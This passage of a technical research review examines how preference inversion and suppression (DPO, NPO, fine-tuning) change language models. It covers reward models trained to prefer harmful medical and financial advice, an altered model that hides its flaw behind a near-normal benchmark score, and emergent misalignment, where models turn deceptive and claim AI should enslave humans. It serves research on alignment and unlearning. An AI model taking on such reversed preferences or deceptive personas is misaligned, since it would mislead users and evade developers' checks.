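If the reference is the model from the previous round, DPO on evenly split labels leaves the model's preference unchanged, which is the same problem as with lapsed preferences. Ordinary fine-tuning on evenly split answers moves the model toward equal probabilities, whatever its earlier preference. In some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, no mixture could restore balance. If a model gives the same answer every time, GRPO has no differences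 to learn from.

Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the final opinions. They told the models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer, scaled down the weight changes from the last round, or trained on the other party's answers. The table gives the share of answers that switched sides, for models with two rounds of training:

| Leaning after round 1, then round 2 | Instruction to switch | Last update scaled down | Further training |
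|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic, Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral, Republican | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| Neutral, Democratic | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic, Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% |
| Republican, Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |

An instruction in the prompt did not reveal that a model's opinion had been reversed. The reversed models resisted the instruction about as well as models that had held one opinion throughout, and better than models that had started out neutral.

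The large numbers in the third column are less surprising than they look, because removing all of the last update would restore the first-round model, which expressed the opposite opinion. Removing part of it should therefore bring back some old answers. Further training is the fairer test of whether the old opinion left a trace. Reversed models switched more often than consistent ones, but hardly more often than models that started neutral. The gap was clearer after three rounds, when reversed models switched 62% and 83% of their answers, compared with 41% and 44% for models that started neutral. This is some evidence of a hidden trace, but it comes from one model and one set of political questions.

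An old preference can also return through new data. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer questions on maths, common sense and general knowledge, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. In every setting, the smaller models differed from each other in the same direction as the models that wrote the answers, although the data contained no opinion questions. A developer who uses the old model to write training replies for an update could therefore reintroduce the preference the update was meant to remove.

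### The pull of earlier training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of text. They call this elasticity and derive it by treating a model as a program that compresses its training data. Suppose a model fits a large dataset $D_1$, a much smaller one $D_2$, and a still smaller addition $D_3$. As $D_3$ grows, the fit to both earlier datasets worsens, and the fit to $D_2$ worsens faster by a factor of the order of

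$$k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

If pre-training used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, alignment would degrade roughly 10,000 times as fast. The proof assumes that text follows a Pareto distribution and that the model fits all three datasets together. Real models are trained on them one after another, so the theorem is suggestive but doesn't prove anything about a particular chatbot.

Ji and colleagues saved snapshots of models during fine-tuning. In all 27 comparisons, training a later snapshot on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse, although some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. They also fine-tuned two models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The scores of models with more of the first kind of training fell faster before levelling off, and ended up lower. The initial drop was steeper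 in larger models and those with more pre-training.

The pull back toward ordinary text can help or hinder an inversion. If the previously preferred response was a trained refusal and the new one reads like ordinary advice on the web, the drift helps the update. But a newly preferred style that is rare in ordinary text could fade when the developer next fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the drift mainly to examples that differ sharply from the aligned model's predictions. Responses that were once rejected and are now preferred will often be such examples, so training on them might also weaken other parts of the model's alignment.

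Retaining a trace of the old preference is different from drifting back to pre-trained behaviour. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested for such a trace in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on positive film reviews, then on negative ones until the models produced positive continuations as often as they had at the start, and then on positive ones again. The models changed faster in the third stage when the first stage had lasted longer. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers.

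Their explanation separates how often a model shows a behaviour from the form it takes. If $S$ is the probability of a positive continuation, the model's distribution is

$$\pi = S\,\pi^{+} + (1-S)\,\pi^{-}$$

where $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are its distributions over positive and negative continuations. Reverse training can restore $S$ without restoring either of them. Two models might each write kind critiques 10% of the time, for example, while only one of them concentrates that 10% on phrases from its old training data. That model would respond more strongly if it saw the data again.

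Huang and colleagues measured the probability of the first-stage data after the behaviour had returned to its starting level. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the log-probability of the positive reviews was −2.874 per token with the longest first stage, compared with −3.000 in the starting model, a difference of about 25 nats over 200 tokens. But 85% of the increase was already present with the shortest first stage. Both stages also teach a model how film reviews read, so a model trained only on negative reviews would be a better comparison. All of these experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show whether DPO leaves the same trace.

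On one robustness test, TRACE failed more than twice as often as full retraining. Old preferences of this kind might be part of the reason, but the test combined inversions with double rejections. Suppressed responses can also return after further training, so fast relearning alone isn't enough to identify an inversion.

### From bad medical advice to bad career advice

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of a reversal that spread. Puri and Prakash started with two strong open reward models, one based on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen3-8B, and wrote 1,000 preference pairs in a single domain, either medicine or finance. Each pair contained one response with sound advice and one with plausible but harmful advice, and they labelled the harmful one as the winner.

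In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. Both replies identify a probable febrile seizure, but the sound one says a doctor should see the child that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to hurry. Puri and Prakash matched the sound and harmful replies for length and hedging in the training data, and had a different language model write the 799 test pairs, so the reward models couldn't rely on one writer's style.

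Before training, neither reward model preferred the harmful reply in any test pair. Afterwards, the Llama model preferred it in most pairs from every domain:

| Test domain | Politeness control | Medical reversal | Financial reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Finance | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home safety | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Law | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Medicine | 22% | 99% | 97% |
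| Relationships | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Sports | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Technology | 6% | 86% | 98% |

Excluding the training domain, the averages are 86.0% for the medical reversal and 97.3% for the financial one. (Another table in the paper lists the financial average as 94.9%, but the domain figures in that table also average 97.3%.) The Qwen model reached 91% and 95%.

The control model shows how much of this comes from narrow training alone. Puri and Prakash trained it on 1,000 medical pairs in which both replies were sound and the politer one was labeled as preferred. It preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs overall, and in 19.4% when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. They suspect that part of this preference comes from style, because both the politer replies in training and the harmful replies in the test set contained more hedges.

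The reversals spread less to questions that were less like requests for advice. On pairs of responses to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama model preferred the harmful response 17% of the time after the medical reversal and 37% after the financial one. The reversals lowered its score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, by only about five points, so someone who downloaded the altered model and checked only its overall score could easily miss the problem.

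### What happened in the language models

Puri and Prakash used the same pairs to train the language models underneath. To measure preferences, they checked which reply had the higher average log-probability per token:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.8% | 54.2% and 56.1% | 66.8% and 71.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.5% | 46.3% and 47.4% | 30.0% and 30.9% |

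In each cell with two figures, the first is for medical training and the second for financial training.

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to inversion than language models. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven. A reward model outputs its score directly, whereas a language model never has to output which of two fixed texts is more likely. DPO's loss can also fall a long way before the order flips, as Theorem 4.1 implies.

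Ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 1.2 to 8% of the time on the eight open-ended questions. The DPO models gave none in 800 answers, so their ranking of fixed texts changed without an obvious change in what they wrote. But the questions didn't ask for advice, and even the reward models mostly kept their old preferences on them, so the result doesn't show that a DPO model would give sound advice to someone with chest pain.

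### Compression and rotation

Inside the reward model, a response becomes a long list of numbers, the vector $h$, at its last token. The reward is the inner product of $h$ with a fixed-length list of weights $w$, called the scalar head:

$$r = \langle w, h\rangle = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two vectors. An angle below 90° gives a positive reward, and one above 90° gives a negative reward. The lengths barely changed in training and neither did the direction of $w$, so the angles account for nearly all of the change. Multiplying out the measurements for the Llama model gives these averages:

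| Version | Angle, sound advice | Angle, harmful advice | Reward, sound | Reward, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Medical reversal | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Financial reversal | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

In every version, the vectors for sound and harmful advice mainly moved closer together. Their angles relative to $w$ started almost 15° apart and ended within 1.5° of each other. The vectors kept their original order in the control, but in the two reversals they rotated slightly past each other, which was enough to give harmful advice the higher reward.

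The gap shrank before the preference reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the medical version had lost about 70% of the original gap but still preferred sound advice in 92% of pairs. This makes sense given the loss function. A pair with a margin of −37 has a loss of about 37, and shrinking the margin to −3 removes more than nine tenths of that loss without changing which response ranks higher.

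The control's compression needs another explanation, because the original model scored polite and less polite replies almost equally. It may come from a small penalty that Puri and Prakash used to keep rewards centred on zero. In its usual form, the penalty is a coefficient, here 0.01, times the square of the sum of the two rewards. Two sound replies that each score 30 would add 36 to the loss, so training would quickly pull both scores towards zero. If so, the compression may come more from this setting than from narrow training in general.

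Some kinds of inversion don't require compression. In the Llama language model, DPO increased the angle between sound and harmful replies from 19° to more than 50°. It is still unknown whether a reward model could invert without compression. Puri and Prakash suggest testing this by training one while keeping its original margins fixed.

### Why a reversal might spread

Researchers first saw this kind of spread in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics, acted deceptively, and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The term "emergent misalignment" now refers to any broad misalignment that follows from narrow training.

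*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned responses to prompts outside the training domain 27 to 35% of the time. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested similar models by having them predict which task a user's coin flip would select. Ordinary models lean towards predicting the harmless task. Fine-tuning on harmful sports or financial advice reversed this bias in Llama 3.1 8B, and all three kinds of advice weakened it in Qwen 2.5 14B. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model changed least.

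The usual explanation for why an inversion spreads to other domains is that they share features. If a model represents harmfulness similarly in every domain, reversing its effect on the reward for medical advice also reverses its effect elsewhere. Suppose harmful medical advice activates a general harm feature with strength 2 and a medical harm feature with strength 1. The smallest weight change that raises the advice's reward by 10 adds 4 to the general feature's weight and 2 to the medical one's, because 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. Harmful career advice that activates only the general feature, also with strength 2, then gains 8 points even though it isn't in the training data.

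There is decent evidence for this. Puri and Prakash cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found a common direction in the internal activity of models trained on different harmful datasets. Steering a model along that direction produces misalignment, and removing the direction suppresses the misalignment. They also found that a narrow solution exists but that the broad one achieves a lower loss for the same size of weight change. The rotation in the reward models fits this account, although Puri and Prakash did not test whether one shared feature caused it.

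Another explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would give the training responses, then plays that character. One model wrote in its reasoning that it needed a "bad boy persona", according to Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code experiments. In another experiment, 90 harmless biographical facts that matched Adolf Hitler led a model to identify as him.

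The forum post *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* cites an Anthropic finding that telling a model its bad training data is bad can stop the bad behavior from spreading beyond that data. Similarly, training on insecure code did not cause broader misalignment when users in the training data had asked for insecure code. A shared harm feature can't easily explain these results alone, because the training responses are equally harmful either way. But this explanation overlaps with role inference, since a model could store a persona as a feature.

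Spread could also come from general damage to a model's safety training or abilities. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on two datasets without malicious content, one about aesthetic tastes and one about scatological ones. The models gave misaligned answers in 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent responses, close to the 4.0% that earlier work had found after training on malicious code. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful content caused the misalignment. General damage is a poor explanation for the reward models, though, because the politeness control had the same amount of training and mostly kept its preference for sound advice.

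### Reversals between acceptable responses

Puri and Prakash reversed a preference for good advice into one for bad advice. A change from preferring gentle feedback to preferring blunt feedback might spread much less to other preferences, because both kinds of feedback can be sound. Their control doesn't settle this, since the original model had no strong preference about politeness to reverse. They also ran most versions only once, and both reward models came from the same developer. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the altered models lost accuracy but their preferences did not invert, so the reversal probably applied more to plausible bad advice than to harm in general.

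Training a new preference can affect a model's other behavior even when the training content is harmless. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) found that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences made several models broadly misaligned, and control experiments suggested that the unpopularity was the cause. A new norm that most people would find odd might therefore carry some risk, even if the individual replies are unobjectionable.

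The political experiments are more reassuring. When Liu and colleagues trained balanced models on one party's answers, the models also moved towards that party on questions outside the training data, though less than on the questions it covered. Scores on eight general benchmarks did not change systematically with the mix of opinions, and three tests of social bias showed no consistent pattern. The preference seems to have spread to related opinions but not much further. Because these models started out balanced, this was not a reversal either.

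I expect the results of the new feedback policy to depend heavily on the prompts in the training data. If every blunt critique answers a user who asked for criticism, the model can learn to be blunt on request. But if a program relabels pairs without checking for that request, the simplest thing for the model to learn is to be blunt in general, which makes it more likely to be blunt with a user whose dog has died.

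## What remains after both responses are suppressed

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot against both old replies about hay fever, and it now writes neither. The model might still represent the homeopathy reply internally, and that reply might return the next time somebody fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. Users who ask about hay fever might get vague, broken or invented answers. People who ask about eczema or herbal tea might get refusals, or worse answers than before.

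Nearly all the measurements of these four residues come from the unlearning of facts or skills, so some have to be adapted before they can be applied to preferences.

### How quickly suppressed material returns

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave the model Yi-6B 100 unlearning requests in a row, covering scientific abstracts and computer code. They then fine-tuned it briefly on the same texts. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the texts to forget and 65.5% on the texts to keep.

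| Method and learning rate | To forget: unlearned, then relearned | To keep: unlearned, then relearned |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, 0.000005 | 51.0%, then 82.7% | 52.3%, then 65.5% |
| NPO, 0.00003 | 37.8%, then 57.0% | 37.9%, then 45.6% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1%, then 80.0% | 6.2%, then 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0%, then 2.1% | 0.0%, then 1.8% |

After unlearning, the two gradient-ascent models had similarly poor accuracy, yet one recovered completely and the other hardly at all. Their internal activations differed much more. Xu and colleagues measured how far each layer's activations had moved in the plane of their two main directions, and the average distance was about 12 for the model that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't. In these runs, forgetting lasted only where training had also badly damaged what the model was supposed to keep.

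A penalty for drifting on retained text prevents that damage, but it can also prevent the forgetting. With this penalty, NPO at the lower learning rate reduced accuracy on the texts to forget by only 1.3 points. TRACE uses a similar penalty, so it would be worth checking how much its suppression term achieves.

Other studies also find that NPO's effect is easy to reverse. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that a little over 100 steps of training on a random part of the forgotten news articles can undo it. Training the model to give a replacement answer doesn't seem to help much. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), Llama 2 models quickly relearned facts about invented authors after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know".

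Relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was hidden, because the relearning data contained the forgotten material and any model would learn something from it. The first NPO model finished above its original accuracy, so the extra training must have taught it something new. Two findings make hidden knowledge more likely. Xu and colleagues restored performance with as little as 10% of the forgotten texts, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on separate, harmless data can bring forgotten content back. But to measure how much was hidden, researchers need to compare the model with one that never learned the material.

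### Removal and concealment

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages until the difference was close to zero and its outputs no longer showed knowledge of Korean.

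When fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned about as slowly as the English-only one. The same thing happened with arithmetic. This is the clearest evidence that two models can behave alike but differ in what they have retained, because the copying was nearly perfect and the experiment had a proper control.

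Copying into a fresh network also helped after three ordinary unlearning methods, not including NPO. A version that uses less compute adds noise to the unlearned model's weights, then retrains it to reproduce its own earlier outputs. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. A developer could try the same thing to remove an old preference, though nobody seems to have tested it on preferences.

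Inspecting the model directly would be easier. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal state on a question about, for example, Harry Potter with its state on the same question without the identifying names. The differences between the two states point in similar directions when the model has learned the concept and scatter when the concept is invented. This pattern separated known from unknown concepts in all ten models tested.

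The method is less reliable after unlearning. Across about 45 combinations of model, concept and unlearning method, more scatter was associated with less recovery when the prompt contained examples. The rank correlation was −0.51, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained, and the relationship could be reversed for other ways of testing recovery. A developer couldn't yet rely on such a measure instead of a relearning test.

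### The toxicity experiments

The idea that preference training hides behaviour predates most of this work. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, training it on pairs in which an ordinary continuation was preferred to a toxic one. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

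DPO hardly changed the weights, and each set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The vectors that promoted toxic words were still there, but many tiny changes across the model's layers combined to activate them less. Lee, Bai and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removed it, and they could bring the toxic behaviour back.

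Later work kept that conclusion but revised the mechanism. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) set only the "toxic" neurons in the original versions of four models to their activity after DPO, which reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer. About half of these neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it. Copying only the shifts away from toxicity into the original models matched or beat DPO in two models and came fairly close in the other two.

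Every pair in these results had an acceptable winner, so in that respect the training resembles an inversion more than a double rejection, although people often cite the results as a warning about suppression. Concealment therefore can't distinguish suppression, since it also occurs with DPO.

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to be more or less sycophantic, and more or less repetitive, using either DPO or ordinary fine-tuning on examples. For each behaviour, they found the small set of internal directions in which the model's activity varied when it showed that behaviour. These directions overlapped with the original ones by an average of 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after ordinary fine-tuning, where 1 means identical. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning tends to rewrite the structure behind a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the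 model uses it.

That fits the toxicity work, but DPO may have preserved more because it changed the models' behavior less. On both of the paper's measures of sycophancy, the DPO models trained in opposite directions ended within 0.04 of each other, while the two fine-tuned models ended more than 0.3 apart. The study gives some reason to expect that an inversion by DPO leaves the old mechanism in place, but it has no suppression arm, so it gives no evidence on whether NPO leaves more or less of it.

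### What the model says instead

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only to move away from an answer tend to produce random tokens instead. However, the NPO model described earlier wrote fluent answers with invented facts.

The replacement seems to be fairly stable, even though nobody chose it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, took the answers that a model gave at the end of NPO training and tested at earlier checkpoints whether the next training step would make those answers more likely. They used the same kind of inner product of gradients as TRACE's weights. For two Llama 3.2 models, the next step favored the final answers at every checkpoint tested. This is a little less informative than it sounds, because training has to lead to wherever it ends up, but some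 of the steps could have made those answers less likely.

They also split DPO's gradient into the part that raises the winner and the part that lowers the loser. On prompts like those in the training data, the winner's part had most of the influence on the model's behavior. On related prompts from another dataset, the winner's part had more influence at first, but the loser's part had more later in training. So after an inversion, the old loser, now the winner, probably shapes replies to familiar prompts, while replies to less familiar prompts may depend partly on what the model was trained to avoid.

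Singh and colleagues prefer to choose the replacement, and train the model to answer "No idea". They also change the loss, because the usual one pushes hardest when the model finds the new answer least likely. If $q$ is the probability of the wanted token, the size of the gradient on the model's output scores is

$$2(1-q) \text{ for the usual loss, and } q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q} \text{ for theirs.}$$

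At $q = 0.01$ these are 1.98 and about 0.05. The penalty that protects the model's other answers has no effect at the start, so the usual loss can do a lot of damage before the penalty begins to limit it. In their experiments, the quality of those other answers dropped early with the usual loss and never recovered, but stayed steady with the new one. A developer who trains a model towards a new hay fever reply could run into the same problem, although "No idea" would be a poor reply to someone with hay fever.

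### Damage to nearby prompts

A linear model shows why neighbours suffer most. Let its prediction for an input $x$ be $\langle\theta, x\rangle$. A gradient step away from a forgotten example $x_f$ changes $\theta$ by some multiple $c\,x_f$, so the prediction for another input $x_q$ changes by

$$c\,\langle x_f, x_q\rangle$$

Forgetting one input greatly changes the model's responses to inputs that point the same way, but doesn't affect its responses to inputs at right angles. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses this case and finds a similar pattern in simple classifiers. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds it in language models, where the retained examples closest to the forgotten ones in the model's representations changed most after unlearning.

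*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang et al., 2025) compared twelve methods and found that multiple-choice scores such as MMLU don't fully reveal how much NPO-type methods over-forget. The loss shows up when the model has to write its own answers. TRACE's steady MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers to nearby questions are intact.

Over-refusal is one kind of neighbour damage. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes an unlearning method that shifts a model's internal state on forgotten material in a chosen direction. When that direction was the one associated with refusing, the model also began to refuse harmless instructions. NPO doesn't target refusals, so it should cause over-refusal mainly where refusing was already the model's next most likely reply, which may well be true of medical questions in a safety-trained chatbot.

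### From facts to preferences

Some of these unlearning results apply directly to learned preferences. NPO uses the same loss whether the text is a fact about an invented author or a recommendation of a homeopathic remedy. In both cases, it pushes less as the text becomes less likely, and it doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Feng and colleagues already apply unlearning losses to alignment. The gap between outputs and hidden state should also appear with preferences, since the toxicity experiments found one after preference training.

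The same standard of success doesn't apply here, because a model that has lost its preference for homeopathy should still be able to answer questions about it and recognise it in a user's message. Surviving internal representations of homeopathy are therefore not a failure in themselves, but a remaining tendency to recommend it is.

Relearning is also harder to interpret for preferences than for facts. If a model is retrained on half the facts about an invented author and the other half come back too, it must have stored them, because it couldn't have guessed them. But a model that never preferred gentle critiques could learn the preference from 50 examples and generalise it to every story it sees. Quick recovery on new prompts is therefore evidence that the old preference remained only if the updated model recovers faster than one that never held it.

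The amount of training data may also matter. The bilingual model had read a billion tokens of Korean, while a preference may rest on a few thousand labels. There could be less of the preference to hide, or it could be easier to restore because learning it changed the weights so little. We can't tell which from the unlearning studies.

### Four tests for both updates

The same four tests apply to both an inversion and a double rejection. The table shows what the evidence and mechanisms suggest for each.

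| Test | After inversion | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood order of the old pair | The old loser gains on the old winner, but may not pass it (measured) | Both fall and the old order may survive (prediction) |
| Speed of recovery | Faster than in a model that never held the preference (limited evidence) | The same (measured for skills, prediction for preferences) |
| Change on nearby prompts | A shift towards the new preference (measured in reward models) | Worse answers or more refusals, without a consistent new preference (prediction from facts) |
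| What the model says instead | Something like the old loser (prediction) | Whatever was next most likely (prediction from facts) |

The first test uses the pair in which the aligned model favours the old winner by 35 nats. Inversion might lower the winner by 20 nats and raise the loser by 20, leaving the loser 5 nats ahead. Suppression might lower both by 20, leaving the winner's 35-nat lead unchanged, so a developer has to record the change in each response separately. The prediction of an unchanged lead is shaky, because suppressing two responses together can lower one much more than the other.

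The second test needs a control. If a model without the old preference takes 200 steps to acquire it and the updated model takes 50, the updated model has kept something. It is hard to say whether the old preference should return faster after suppression or after inversion. Suppression may leave the old order intact, so further training would only have to make the old winner common again, whereas after an inversion it would also have to displace the old loser. But Fan and colleagues found that NPO-type methods generally withstood retraining on the forgotten material better than other families, one of which includes DPO with a refusal as the winner. That suggests the opposite, though neither consideration comes from a test on preferences.

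The direction of the change on nearby prompts should distinguish inversion from suppression better than its size does. After an inversion towards bluntness, replies to other requests for feedback should become blunter. After both critiques are suppressed, those replies might become shorter, vaguer or stranger, with no shared direction. But if the model is trained to prefer a third reply, such as a polite referral, over both critiques, suppression could also have a shared direction, because referrals would probably become more common elsewhere.

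The last test looks the most promising because it doesn't depend on hidden states and shows the difference between the two losses most clearly. It still requires asking each question in several ways. Singh and colleagues counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on 15 paraphrases of a question, with and without other examples in the prompt. Testing this way raised measured accuracy on forgotten facts by up to 43% over a single question. The untouched model's score also rose, by 31%, so part of the increase comes from giving a model more chances.

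### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Comparing the two updates properly would mean inverting and suppressing the same pairs in copies of the same model. No published study appears to do this, though several come close:

- Sen Sharma and colleagues use both updates in one model, but on different pairs.
- *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) compares DPO on 40,000 safety pairs with unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples, with the same data for retention. The examples in the two arms differ, and the DPO arm doesn't reverse an earlier preference.
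- *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) trains on the same pairs with normal and swapped labels, and *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) reverses preferences about values. Neither has a suppression arm.
- Peleg and colleagues apply DPO and NPO to the same models and concepts, but their DPO winners are texts to retain and not the old losers.

The experiment needs pairs that one new policy would invert and another would rule out entirely. The story critiques would do. One policy could require blunt criticism, and the other could forbid the chatbot from judging users' fiction and have it suggest a writing group. The researchers would first use DPO to teach a model to prefer gentle critiques, so that they knew how strong the old preference was, and keep a control model that never saw those pairs. They would then train copies of the first model in four ways:

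1. Reversed DPO on each pair.
2. NPO on both responses.
3. DPO that prefers the suggestion of a writing group to both responses.
4. The same number of steps on unrelated retained pairs only.

The third arm is needed because the first two differ in two ways. Reversed DPO gives the model a reply to move towards, and that reply is the old loser. If the third arm behaved like the first, the trace would come from giving the model a replacement, whether or not it was the old loser.

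All the arms should use the same frozen reference model, retained data and prompt order, and each should be run with several random seeds. They should also end equally far from the reference, because otherwise differences between them could come from the size of the update rather than its kind. In the four-response model, the idealised inversion ended at a KL divergence of 0.21 nats from the starting model, while suppressing both replies moved it 1.58 nats, more than seven times as far.

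If suppression stops at the same KL divergence as the inversion, 0.21 nats, the model still gives the old winner 44% of the time, compared with 30% after the inversion. Suppression has to reach 0.63 nats to bring that rate down to 30%. The researchers should therefore save checkpoints throughout training and compare the arms twice, once at equal KL divergence and once at an equal rate of gentle critiques. A difference that appears in only one comparison may come from how the arms were matched.

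Researchers could then run the four tests on every copy, using the same relearning examples and a fixed set of nearby prompts. After studying labelled copies from other seeds, someone could try to identify which training each copy had received from its replies alone. If they did no better than chance, the two updates might still differ inside the model, but users would be unable to notice the difference.
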